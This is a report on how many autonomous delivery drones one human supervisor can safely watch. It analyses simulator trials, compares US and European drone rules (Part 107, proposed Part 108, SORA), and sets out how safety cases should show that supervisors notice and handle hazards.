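Eye tracking showed that about half of the pilots' glances went to the crewed-aircraft display. The researchers conclude that the pilots were engaged and concentrating on their main job, which was to decide whether traffic or weather required a pause. That seems right, but it also means that much of their work did not depend on the number of drones, because assessing an approaching helicopter takes about as long with 30 drones in the air as with 90.

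The pilots paid much less attention to each drone in the large fleet. Their recorded viewing time on the drone display averaged about 11 minutes per pilot in the first trial and just under 10 in the second. Divided by the average number of drones in the air, that is about 24 seconds an hour for each drone in a small fleet and under 8 seconds in the large one. This does no harm if the drones handle their own problems, but it would matter if a supervisor had to notice a fault the software had missed.

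The researchers tested situation awareness with three questions in every ten-minute part. They asked which aircraft in the outer part of the traffic display was behaving most erratically, whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether the pilot expected the system's operability to change in the next two. None of the questions tested what the pilot knew about an individual delivery drone.

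The questions were also fairly easy to answer correctly. When no simulated crewed aircraft was approaching, the name of any aircraft on the display counted as correct. The right answer to the other two questions was always "no", though during bad weather it counted only if the pilot had already paused the system.

The pilots' difficulty with the weather therefore does not show in the total scores. In the first trial, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer more than two minutes after the weather report changed, mostly because they had not noticed the change or had not reacted to it. Three were still wrong at the next question, more than five minutes after the change. In total, seven of the 12 answers were wrong in the only part of the trial that required an intervention. In the second trial, the published percentages imply two wrong answers out of 12. One pilot failed to identify the approaching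 aircraft in both trials while it was on the display.

The researchers could not alter Wing's normal weather tools, so they showed the weather on a slide of coded text that they changed by hand. Pilots might notice bad weather sooner with the normal tools. Even so, the result is a reason not to use an average awareness score, since routine periods can supply most of the correct answers.

### Whether the results debunk the theory

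Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk" the traditional theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The results do count against a simple version of that theory, in which every additional drone takes up a fixed share of a pilot's attention. If that were true, more than doubling the fleet should have clearly raised workload, but the averages barely changed. However, the study's design could have missed a real effect in several ways.

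The pilots always supervised the large fleet second, when they already knew the task, the questions and the kinds of event to expect. Many said they had felt busier at the start of the first trial because they did not know what was coming, and the researchers attribute the better answers about the weather to learning. Practice could have lowered workload by as much as the extra drones raised it. Giving half the pilots the large fleet first would have helped to separate the two effects.

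Six pilots is also a very small sample. In a simple before-and-after comparison of six people, the average change must be slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes to reach statistical significance, so a moderate effect could easily miss that threshold. The researchers calculated that their design had good power to detect a medium-sized effect, and they analysed workload second by second, but those thousands of readings still came from only six people. The comparison between 10 and 24 launch sites is weaker still, because it compares two separate groups of three pilots.

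The lack of a significant effect does not show that fleet size has no effect on workload. To show that the effect is negligible, researchers would have to choose the smallest increase in workload that would matter, such as five points, and then show that the range of increases compatible with their data ends below it. Adams and colleagues report no such test. They did find a statistically reliable effect of fleet size when two crewed aircraft approached, though it was very small and left workload well within the normal range.

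The large fleet was also smaller than planned for some pilots. It averaged 90 drones in the first week of testing but only 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why. The study still compares a small fleet with one at least twice its size, but it provides less evidence about fleets of 80 to 100 drones than it was designed to.

More importantly, no drone in the experiment lost its link, ran short of battery or flew into anything, and the pilots faced the same number of unexpected events with both fleet sizes. In a real fleet, more drones would mean more faults. At ASSURE's rate of one unexpected event per drone per week, and with 12 hours of flying a day, a supervisor would see one about every three hours with 29 drones in the air and about every 66 minutes with 76. The chance of two faults at once would rise even faster. Wing's software might resolve most faults, but the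 experiment did not test that or measure what happens when the software cannot resolve one.

The trials were also too short to show the effects of boredom, which builds up over long shifts. The pilots rated their workload with the large fleet at 18.4, below the study's underload threshold of 20, so they may be at more risk from too little work than from too much.

The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that six experienced pilots could watch for traffic and weather for an hour without overload while 60 to 90 reliable simulated drones operated autonomously.

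### Why autonomy may matter more than numbers

Adams and colleagues argue that the theory dates from the early 2010s and concerned ground robots with much less autonomy. Wing's drones can respond to unexpected events quickly and predictably without a human command, so adding a drone does not necessarily add a task. The researchers therefore expect other features of the job to predict performance better than the number of aircraft.

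This fits the fan-out equation. If a drone hardly ever needs individual attention, its activity time is very long and the equation allows an enormous fleet. The equation is then no longer useful, because the supervisor's work comes from events that affect the whole operation, such as a storm. Pausing 90 drones with a single command takes no longer than pausing 30.

The researchers offer drone light shows as a compelling example of one pilot managing many aircraft. The Orlando accident, four months after their report, shows the limits of that example, because autonomy had increased the number of drones the pilot could launch far more than the number he could rescue. He had little to do for each of the nearly 500 drones while the plan was right, but once it was wrong he had almost no way to help.

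A simulation with only four aircraft supports the argument better. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes certified pilots who supervised large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a simulated wildfire. The pilots gave take-off commands, changed flight paths to avoid other aircraft, and answered radio instructions from the person coordinating the operation. They managed all four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance fell when other aircraft entered the area, especially when two arrived at once from distant places. Wing's pilots supervised far more drones and had no comparable difficulty with crewed aircraft, probably because they only had to watch those aircraft, not steer around them. The comparison is loose because the pilots and measures differed, but it suggests that what a supervisor must do for each aircraft matters more than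 the number of aircraft.

*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA test in which one event affected several drones at once. The researchers closed part of the airspace without warning while pilots were supervising simulated deliveries. The pilots then had to reroute several drones, either by hand or with automated help. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they worked remotely, giving spoken instructions to a researcher at the controls.

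With automated help, pilots responded faster, found more efficient routes and reported a lower workload. But even without help, they nearly always kept the drones out of the closed area, so the trial could not show much improvement in safety. Drones that also had to avoid terrain often needed more than one new route, which took extra work. In such cases the number of drones still matters, unless the software can replan all their routes together.

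Wing and Oregon State planned a second phase to find what does make supervision harder, such as a larger area, more drones in the same space, or more varied geography. In October 2025, Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* repeated the finding that fleet size had little effect on performance but gave no second-phase results, and the team does not appear to have published any by October 2026. The list of planned conditions does not mention drone faults, although testing several drone failures at once would be the most direct way to find out how many drones one person can safely supervise.

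## How aviation rules count the human supervisor

In Wing's simulator, one pilot supervised up to about 90 drones. Part 107, the rule that governs most small drones in the United States, limits a pilot to one drone at a time unless the FAA gives special permission. The FAA has proposed another rule, Part 108, for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody responsible for the drone can see it directly. Europe and several other places use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The three differ on who has to watch, what that person must be able to do, how many drones they may supervise, and what the operator has to prove.

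| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 | SORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches? | A certificated pilot who can see the drone | A flight coordinator, who needs no pilot certificate | A crew that the operator defines |
| What must they be able to do? | Direct the drone well enough to keep the flight legal | Oversee individual flights, mostly through simple commands | Carry out the operator's approved procedures |
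| How many drones? | One, without a waiver | The limits apply to the company's fleet | No fixed number |
| What must the operator prove? | Nothing extra, except to get a waiver | That the company and aircraft meet set standards | More as the risk to people rises |

### Part 107: one pilot, one drone

Part 107, which took effect in 2016, makes one person responsible for each flight: the remote pilot in command, who must hold an FAA certificate. The FAA has registered more than 480,000 of these pilots, according to an article republished by the International Cessna 120-140 Association. *Regulation of US Airspace in the Autonomous Age*, a handbook chapter, describes the remote pilot as the central actor, who must "see and avoid" hazards without the help of technology. An observer may watch the drone, but the pilot must still be able to see it throughout the flight.

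Under Part 107, each drone needs its own pilot, but the pilot doesn't have to steer it. Section 107.19 requires only that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft so that it stays within the rules, so a person watching a drone fly a preprogrammed mapping route is on the loop and legal. Commercial UAV News describes Part 107 as built around a dedicated pilot exercising direct control, which is right about the dedicated pilot but wrong about direct control.

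Section 107.35 prohibits anyone from acting as remote pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time, no matter how well the drones fly themselves or how far apart they are. An inspector can check compliance by counting, which is an advantage over any rule based on workload. But the limit is the same whatever the task, and a pilot who has stopped paying attention may be unable to supervise even one drone.

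The FAA can waive section 107.35 for an applicant who describes the operation and explains why it is safe. Light shows depend on this waiver. The Sky Elements certificate relies on fences, landing thresholds and a second pilot rather than on anyone attending to each drone. These measures leave the person in charge to decide whether the whole show should start or stop.

According to DRONELIFE (2025), even a company-wide permission under Part 107 had to be in one person's name, and that person took on the responsibility and liability. This is one reason waivers are slow to scale. They are not available for paid deliveries beyond line of sight, because the FAA may not waive the line-of-sight requirement for carrying other people's property for hire. Wing and Amazon instead fly under air-carrier certificates and individual exemptions.

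### Part 108: a coordinator and a supervisor

Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case permission with a standing rule. The FAA published the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), it covers flights up to 400 feet above the ground by aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), so it extends far beyond small drones.

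Two new positions replace the remote pilot. The operations supervisor is responsible for the overall safety and security of the operation, according to the FAA's fact sheet. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-spraying pilots, says the flight coordinator has "tactical oversight of individual aircraft". The law firm Perkins Coie notes that neither needs a pilot certificate.

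The flight coordinator watches the drones, and so is the supervisor in the sense used in earlier sections. The operations supervisor is closer to a manager. Even specialist writers mix up the two titles. DroneXL (2025) describes the operations supervisor's role as making sure that the automation is doing its job, which sounds more like the coordinator's role.

Dividing the role in two could help with an accident like Tolleson. An operations supervisor could set the rule for a missing drone in advance, and a flight coordinator could apply it within seconds. But it could also hurt if each assumed that the other had thought about missing aircraft. The company's written procedures have to assign that responsibility, because the job titles alone don't.

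### Less manual control

The FAA's proposal relies on automation to fly the aircraft and keep it away from others. It uses the term "simplified user interaction" for controls that leave the flying to the software. The coordinator might send a drone home or to another landing place, but would not normally steer it with sticks. Outside companies that the FAA certifies separately under a proposed Part 146 could supply automated services such as traffic management.

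The FAA's reasoning, given in its preamble, is that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease." The agency adds that the industry has come to rely on technology for safe flight partly because a drone has nobody on board to take over.

An incident in 2023 gives some support for removing the control sticks. The Notre Dame group's drone climbed to 734 feet because control passed to a supervisor whose throttle was slightly out of place. Staff who have never flown by hand would probably do worse than that supervisor. A command such as "land at the nearest pad" is harder to get wrong than manual control.

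The training company Drone U disagreed in part. Its *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments on the proposal, recommended that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions. But manual flying is hardest in those conditions, because the link may be slow and the drone is out of sight. An override could still save a drone whose navigation has failed near the operator, but a second automatic fallback seems better for one over a distant suburb.

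### Fleet limits that apply to the company

A company could fly under Part 108 with either a permit or a certificate. Permits are for lower-risk work in eight categories, which DRONELIFE lists as training, flight testing, demonstrations, package delivery, agriculture, aerial surveying, civic interest and recreation. Certificates are for operations that are riskier because of the size, weight or speed of the aircraft or the size of the fleet. With a permit, a company could have up to 100 active aircraft for package delivery and up to 25 for agriculture, surveying or civic interest work.

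These ceilings apply to the company's total number of aircraft, regardless of how many flight coordinators are on duty. For 100 drones, the ratio is 100 per coordinator with one on duty and 20 with five. Any limit on the number of aircraft per coordinator has to come from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's instructions or the company's procedures. In the Wing trial, one pilot supervised about three quarters as many simulated drones as a delivery permit allows an entire company.

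An organisation that goes above the ceiling faces closer scrutiny. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FAA would review the proposed operations before issuing a certificate and oversee them afterwards. The operator would also have to develop a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and controlling risks. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, adds that operators would keep detailed records and ensure that staff are qualified and fit for duty. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet FAA-accepted standards.

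The threshold is a poor measure of supervision. A company with 90 drones and one coordinator could operate under a permit, while one with 110 drones and ten coordinators would need a certificate. The threshold is still a sensible way to ration inspectors' time, because a large fleet can do more damage.

### The wait for a final rule

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal to issue a final rule, so the deadline was 7 December 2026. The FAA had already missed an earlier target of around April 2026, set by an executive order. On 10 July, the agency sent its final text to the White House office that reviews federal regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the review was still under way.

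The FAA had not published the final text by then, so the positions, fleet limits and controls described here come from the proposal and could change. In January 2026, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened the comment period on right-of-way and on electronic conspicuity, the devices that make an aircraft visible to others by radio. This was the clearest sign of where the agency had doubts. It did not single out the flight coordinator's duties or qualifications.

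### SORA: risk decides how much proof

Neither US rule adjusts its requirements for the supervisor very finely. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), by contrast, the evidence required about the crew depends on how many people a crash could hurt and how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, wrote the method and published version 2.5 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union's aviation agency adopted that version in EASA (2025) for the "specific" category of drone flight, which falls between everyday low-risk flying and operations that need full certification.

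European law puts most duties on the operator, which can be a company. The operator must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the flight is autonomous, make sure that each of the pilot's tasks is assigned to someone.

To use SORA, the operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. For a drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second, the class is 3 where there are fewer than five people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in density adds one, so over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre the class is 6. The operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute.

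The next step is the air risk class, which runs from *a* (almost no chance of meeting a crewed aircraft) to *d*. In uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet, the class is usually *b* over countryside and *c* over a town.

The two classes together set the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. JARUS presents this as a table, but the table reduces to a simple calculation:

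SAIL = the higher of (ground risk class − 1) and the air risk value

The air risk value is 1 for class *a*, 2 for *b*, 4 for *c* and 6 for *d*, and SAIL is never below I. The method doesn't cover flights with a ground risk class above 7. It uses the higher of the ground and air values, not their average, so an empty field below doesn't compensate for busy airspace.

### The objectives that concern people

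The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of operational safety objectives, five of which directly concern human error. DroneTalks gives the level of rigour required for each of the five, and the British regulator's current text gives the same levels for crew coordination, error recovery and the control interface.

| Objective | SAIL I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
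| 16: Crew members coordinate | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 17: Crew is fit to operate | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 18: Automation protects the aircraft from pilot error | – | – | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 19: The system recovers safely from human error | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 20: The control interface suits the mission | – | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

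Fitness covers tiredness, illness and similar problems. At the low level, the operator needs a policy for how crew members declare themselves fit before a flight. At the medium level, the operator sets and logs duty and rest times, and at the high level it also needs medical checks and a system for managing fatigue. These requirements address people's condition at the start and end of their shifts. The students in Wohleber's experiment became less accurate within two hours, which is shorter than almost any duty limit, so a duty log would not have shown the decline.

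Objective 18 has a similar gap. It concerns the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. The drone that climbed to 734 feet was higher than it was allowed to fly, but it may never have left its envelope. The operator would therefore also need a height limit in the software.

At the low level, the UK CAA's *OSO 19* requires systems that detect or recover from human errors to follow industry best practices. A drone that requires confirmation before cutting its motors in flight would be one such system. The applicant declares compliance and provides evidence, which the regulator may assess.

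SORA comes closest to testing the supervisor and the software together in its interface objective. From the medium level upwards, the UK CAA's *OSO 20* requires the operator to show, through a human-factors evaluation based on demonstrations or simulations, that the interface is appropriate for the mission. The difficulty of that test depends on what goes wrong during it. For example, no drone failed in Wing's trial, so a regulator could learn little from it about how the interface performs during a failure.

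SORA does set time limits for one kind of intervention, avoiding an approaching crewed aircraft. Under its annex on avoiding other aircraft, the pilot's tools in air risk class *c* should allow a decision within five seconds of the first indication of traffic, and the drone must carry out the command within three more seconds. A helicopter at 60 metres per second and a drone at 20, flying straight at each other, close by 640 metres in those eight seconds, so the crew needs to know about the helicopter at a considerably greater distance.

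A five-second response is demanding. In NASA's wildfire experiment, certified pilots with a software assistant took 34 seconds on average to act on falling visibility. The tasks differ, and an approaching helicopter is more obviously urgent, but an operator would be unwise to assume a five-second response without measuring it.

### A medicine flight over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to deliver medicine with a drone that is 1.2 metres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. It will fly at 100 metres, beyond anyone's sight, in uncontrolled airspace over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The calculation for this example follows SORA 2.5.

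With no special precautions, the ground risk class is 6, which gives a value of 5. The air risk class is *c*, which gives 4. The SAIL is the higher of the two values, so the flight is at SAIL V.

The company then argues that most people below will be indoors, where a drone this light is unlikely to hurt them. If the authority accepts this, SORA lowers the ground risk class by one point. A parachute that meets the medium standard lowers it by another, to 4, which gives a value of 3. Air risk is now the higher of the two and sets the level at SAIL IV, so a better parachute would not lower it.

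To get a lower air risk class, the company must show that crewed aircraft are much rarer along this route than over a typical town. If the authority agrees to class *b*, the air risk value drops to 2, and the flight is at SAIL III because the ground value of 3 is higher.

| What the company must show | No precautions (V) | Shelter and parachute (IV) | Quieter airspace too (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
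| Crew coordination | High | Medium | Medium |
| Crew fitness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Protection from pilot error | High | Medium | Low |
| Recovery from human error | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Control interface | Medium | Medium | Low |

At SAIL III, the company no longer has to test its control screen in a demonstration or simulation, but the screen is the same one it had at SAIL V and the supervisor is no more likely to notice a fault. Less proof is justified because the parachute has made a crash less harmful and the quiet airspace has made a collision less likely, as long as nobody treats a low SAIL as evidence that supervision works.

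The SAIL calculation does not include the number of drones. If one supervisor watches ten of these flights, each is still at SAIL III, even though the supervisor may have to leave one drone waiting to deal with another. EASA's text does include a term for multiple simultaneous operations, and an operator would have to cover them in its procedures, training and interface evaluation. The interface evaluation is lightest at SAIL III, so a regulator concerned about the number of drones per supervisor may have to ask for more than the minimum.

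DRONELIFE (2026) points out that SORA is a tool for assessing risk, not a standard of human performance, and that each EU member state largely decides what counts as a fit operator. Two countries could therefore accept different shift lengths for the same medicine flight. Some discretion is useful because a quiet rural route and a busy urban one need different staffing, but without a common measure, authorities have difficulty learning from each other's experience.

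### The case for holding the company responsible

DLA Piper calls Part 108's approach a "corporate responsibility model". In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, supports moving responsibility to the certificate holder and argues that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited growth. Badgi (2026) lists faster emergency response and infrastructure inspection among the benefits in *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

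The industry has a commercial interest in needing fewer pilots, but the safety argument is still good. At Tolleson, the company decided how often to scan for cranes and when the next drone would leave. At Lake Eola, the pilot made the errors, but the company had no formal second check of the critical settings. If the law puts all the responsibility on the pilot, the FAA can take away one person's certificate and leave the same procedure in place for the next pilot.

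A company can also do things that no individual can, such as change the software for a whole fleet overnight, compare thousands of flights, and hire a second coordinator. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper by the standards body ASTM, notes that old assumptions about the role of the operator (the organisation that runs the aircraft) come into question as software takes over operational decisions. Under a company-based rule, the organisation that buys or writes the software has to answer for what the software does.

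### What pilots and other commenters object to

The FAA received about 3,100 comments by the October 2025 deadline, which it had twice refused to extend. Groups including the Air Line Pilots Association and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) raised questions. The commenters wanted different things. Drone U favoured authorising companies instead of certifying individual pilots, and also asked for the manual override.

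DroneXL published a proposal to keep a certificated remote pilot for low-risk BVLOS flights, flown manually or on simple preprogrammed routes. The proposal uses the term "human in the loop" for both, although a pilot watching a preprogrammed route is on the loop. It would suit a surveyor with one drone, who already has a certificate and gains little from a corporate structure. It would help delivery companies less, because the cost they most want to avoid is having one pilot per drone.

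The FAA's stated reason for dropping the certificate is that pilots now do less. That explains why a coordinator may not need to know how to fly, but it is a weaker reason for lowering the standard for the person who remains. As Bainbridge argued, that person may need more training. A certificate in supervision, with tests on faults and alarms, would address this need without requiring anyone to learn to fly manually.

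Airlines already have a role similar to the coordinator's. A US airline dispatcher works on the ground, holds an FAA certificate, and shares responsibility with the captain for planning a flight and delaying it if necessary. Duquette, a former dispatcher, argues in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that the FAA should tighten ambiguous wording in the proposal and hold anyone entrusted with operational decisions to a higher standard of accountability. An employee whose certificate is at stake has a reason to refuse an unsafe launch and some standing to do so, whereas a coordinator without a certificate may have to rely on the company's goodwill. Individual accountability is still no guarantee, since the Orlando pilot had full legal authority to delay the show and did not use it.

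Pilots of crewed aircraft object most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rule, under which a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would generally have to give way to a Part 108 drone. AVweb lists exceptions around airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. NAAA considers it even more dangerous that drones would have right-of-way over all other aircraft, including those that do broadcast, within 50 feet of power lines and in similar "shielded areas".

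This affects supervision because it shifts the work of avoiding a collision from the drone's side to a pilot who may not be able to do it. Suppose a crop-spraying pilot flying at 60 metres per second first sees a small drone 300 metres ahead. Even if the drone is hovering, the pilot has five seconds to avoid it, and much of that time goes to working out what the object is. The drone's coordinator may get no warning, because the system may rely on a broadcast that the spraying aircraft isn't making.

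According to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, the FAA considered requiring every low-flying aircraft to broadcast, but it proposed the right-of-way change instead. It has so far responded to the criticism by reopening comments on this part of the proposal. AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

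The law requires the FAA to give reasoned responses to significant concerns, and its detailed replies are due with the final rule. DLA Piper notes that the agency may not disclose the changes it is considering during the review. Until the FAA publishes its replies, commenters have the preamble's explanation of why pilots matter less, but no answer on how many drones one coordinator may safely watch.

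## What a safety case should show about attention and intervention

Until the FAA limits how many drones one coordinator may watch, a company that wants one person to supervise 20 has to justify that number. Drone missions that existing rules don't allow need an FAA-approved safety case. ASSURE's *A19 Final Report* (2021) predicted that such cases would remain common for many years, because missions vary widely and standards take a long time to write. It also found that the cases operators submit differ significantly, so one may test how the supervisor responds while another lists only the supervisor's qualifications.

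### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the drone tolerates battery failures." An argument breaks the claim into narrower ones, until each is specific enough for a test report, an analysis or a flight log to support it. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2017) uses a battery as an example. One branch of its argument covers every known way the battery can fail. A short-circuit analysis supports the claim that the design eliminates short circuits, but the claim about overheating has no evidence yet, and the diagram of the argument marks it as unfinished. The other branch relies on backup systems and assumes that they fail independently of each other.

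An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but does not prove. Writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it. In this example, a reviewer might ask whether one faulty charger could damage both the main battery and its backup. If it could, good test results for each battery separately would not be enough to support the argument.

The evidence also has to support the specific claim being made. A certificate is good evidence that a supervisor once knew the rules, but it does little to show that they will notice, three hours into a night shift, a fault that triggers no alarm.

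Clothier and colleagues combine these arguments with bow tie diagrams. The middle of the diagram shows the moment when control of a hazard is lost, such as when a drone gets too close to an aeroplane. Causes are on the left and possible consequences are on the right. Between them are barriers, which are measures that stop a cause from leading to the event or the event from leading to harm. A supervisor can be one of these barriers.

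### What published cases claim about the supervisor

*A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* proposes generating a safety case automatically whenever a small drone requests entry to controlled airspace. Its partial model of pilots, aircraft, missions and weather allows 288,202 combinations, too many to write a case for each by hand. Engineers instead write one general argument with blanks that software fills in for each flight.

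The paper gives two examples. The first relies entirely on the pilot, who is trusted to make the more detailed safety checks if they have an FAA certificate and enough flight hours. The second, for pilots without that evidence, compares the weather and planned flight time with the drone's published limits. A DJI Mini 4 Pro passes in gusts of 6 metres per second because its limit is 10. A cheap DEERC D20 fails in gusts of 8 metres per second. Its manual warns against flying in wind but gives no figure, so the case assumes a limit of 3 metres per second.

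That default is sensible because it counts missing information about the drone against the flight, but it doesn't do the same for missing information about the pilot's attention. Neither example includes a claim that the pilot will notice a change in the wind or act on it in time. The pilot at Lake Eola, who had worked about 300 shows, would probably have passed the first example. But the examples are only small demonstrations of a method, and people the researchers had surveyed about such a system stressed the importance of a human on the loop.

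Denney, Pai and Whiteside's *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* describes a fuller case, which the FAA approved for NASA trials with a fleet of small drones. Some flew beyond visual line of sight over sparsely populated land. The pilot's actions were one barrier among several, including ground-based radar, an independent way to abort the flight, and emergency procedures. The case also listed the crew's loss of situation awareness as a possible cause of an accident. Listing it is better than assuming that the crew will stay aware, because the case must then include barriers against the loss.

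The loss of awareness appears in two of the bow tie diagrams as a cause of the same event. Denney and colleagues warn that assessing such an event separately in each diagram can underestimate the total risk. Their software also flags a control that appears twice on one path to an accident. But one diagram relies on the pilot both before and after a drone gets too close to an aircraft, under differently described controls. A pilot who missed the approaching aircraft the first time may well miss it again, and a check for repeated controls might not reveal that both controls depend on the same person.

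*Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes an earlier NASA safety case for drones that crossed a narrow corridor off northern Alaska while staff watched a radar display for other aircraft. A drone halfway along the corridor needed up to 441.4 seconds to get clear, including 30 seconds to turn around. An intruding aircraft at 250 knots would cover 30.65 nautical miles in that time, and the team added one more mile as a margin.

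The radar's specified range was 40.5 nautical miles, but flight tests measured only 33. For an intruder flying at 250 knots towards the end of the corridor where the radar stood, this cut the spare time from about two minutes to 19 seconds. The 441.4 seconds covered only the drone's flight, so people had to notice the intruder, decide and give a command within the spare time. Recognising that the radar operator now had less time to decide, the team let drones enter the corridor only after staff had watched the airspace for a set period, found it clear and judged that it was likely to stay clear. This is safer than asking the operator to decide faster.

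### An argument for one supervisor and 20 drones

Suppose a company wants one supervisor to watch 20 delivery drones over a suburb. One hazard is that a drone may be heading into wind too strong for it. The company claims that the supervisor will get the drone to safety before it loses control. That claim depends on six narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
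|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is told of the hazard | Tests show an alert at the right wind speed for each type of drone | A flight log shows dangerous wind but no alert |
| The supervisor notices | Supervisors respond to unannounced test alerts late in real shifts | Alerts stay unopened until it is too late |
| The supervisor understands | Supervisors can name the affected drone and predict what it will do next | Supervisors respond quickly but choose the wrong drone |
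| There is enough time | Even the slowest responses fit the intervention window when several drones need help | One realistic combination of events takes too long |
| The command works | Drones confirm that they have carried it out, in every flight mode | The software ignores it in one mode, or the link fails in strong wind |
| The supervisor does not make matters worse | Drones do at least as well after an intervention as they would have done alone | A drone that would have landed safely crashes after a change of route |

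A single log entry may support some of these claims but not others. "Alert acknowledged after four seconds" is evidence that the supervisor was told and noticed, but someone can click a button without understanding the alert. To test understanding, the company could pause a simulated event and ask the supervisor what the drone will do next.

The last claim is the easiest to leave out. To test it, the company has to compare each intervention with what the drone would have done by itself, for instance by replaying the event in a simulator without the supervisor's command. Otherwise it may count an unnecessary but harmless intervention as a rescue.

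Before it runs the trials, the company should decide what would defeat each claim. If it waits, it will be tempted to blame a missed alert on a bad day or an unusual supervisor. The causal scenarios from STPA are a good source of test conditions.

The company also needs to list its assumptions, such as that the supervisor has no other duties, that the weather service reports a change within a minute, and that no more than 20 drones fly at once. A reviewer can then ask what happens during a lunch break, when a colleague might supervise this fleet as well as their own.

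### Multiplying the six steps

Suppose each of the six steps works 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, all six work together about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74), so the supervisor fails in about one hazard in four, although each step looks reliable. For the whole chain to work 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 600 hazards.

The multiplication is correct if the company measures each step under the same conditions and only in events where the earlier steps worked. It can mislead if the company measures each step separately and multiplies the averages, as with the rushed supervisor's errors in the hazard-tree example. The next example uses invented figures. Nine hazards in ten affect a single drone on a quiet shift, and the tenth is a storm that affects the whole fleet.

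| Conditions | Each step works | All six steps work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quiet shift | 99% | 94% |
| Storm | 60% | 5% |
| True average over all hazards | 95% | 85% |
| Result of multiplying the averages | 95% | 74% |

Multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 74%, which is too low overall because the failures cluster in storms. But it is far too high for storms, when the supervisor almost always fails. A regulator could not see this even from the true average of 85%. If all 20 drones needed help in a storm, the supervisor could expect to save about one. A safety case should therefore report the supervisor's success rate separately for the worst conditions in which the case relies on the supervisor.

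A shared cause can also make the supervisor and the software fail together. Suppose the drone's own wind protection fails in one storm in 100, and the supervisor fails in one in ten. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure in one storm in 1,000. But if half of the software's failures come from a faulty weather feed that also keeps the supervisor from knowing to intervene, both fail in at least one storm in 200, five times the calculated rate.

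Clothier and colleagues call barriers independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. To support a claim of independence, they look for common causes of failure and for differences in the data and equipment that the barriers use. In this example, the company could give the drones their own wind sensors. Adding a second supervisor would help much less, because both supervisors would see the same faulty weather report.

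### When 20 drones need help at once

The time available also depends on how many drones need help at once. If a weather front triggers alerts for all 20 drones and the supervisor spends 15 seconds on each, dealing with them all takes 300 seconds. With an intervention window of 60 seconds, the supervisor can deal with only four of them in time.

If the same 20 alerts came one at a time over an hour, they would take a twelfth of the supervisor's time, and each drone could get help within 15 seconds. The total work is the same in both cases, so the average hourly workload cannot show which one the supervisor faced. A company that tests its supervisors with one emergency at a time has evidence only for the easier case.

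A single command that lands the whole fleet could cut the 300 seconds to 15. But a mistake would affect all 20 drones, and some might be over a road or heading for the same landing pad. It would be better for each drone to detect the wind and find its own landing place. If 18 of the 20 did so, the supervisor could deal with the other two in 30 seconds, provided the display showed which two they were.

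### What 300 successful trials can show

If supervisors respond correctly in 300 trials in a row, this result supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that their failure rate is below about 1%. Supervisors who failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
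|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In NASA's wildfire experiment, all ten pilots acted on the failing battery when they had the software assistant. By this calculation, a failure rate as high as 26% would be compatible with that result. A safety case would need many more trials before it could rely on pilots to respond.

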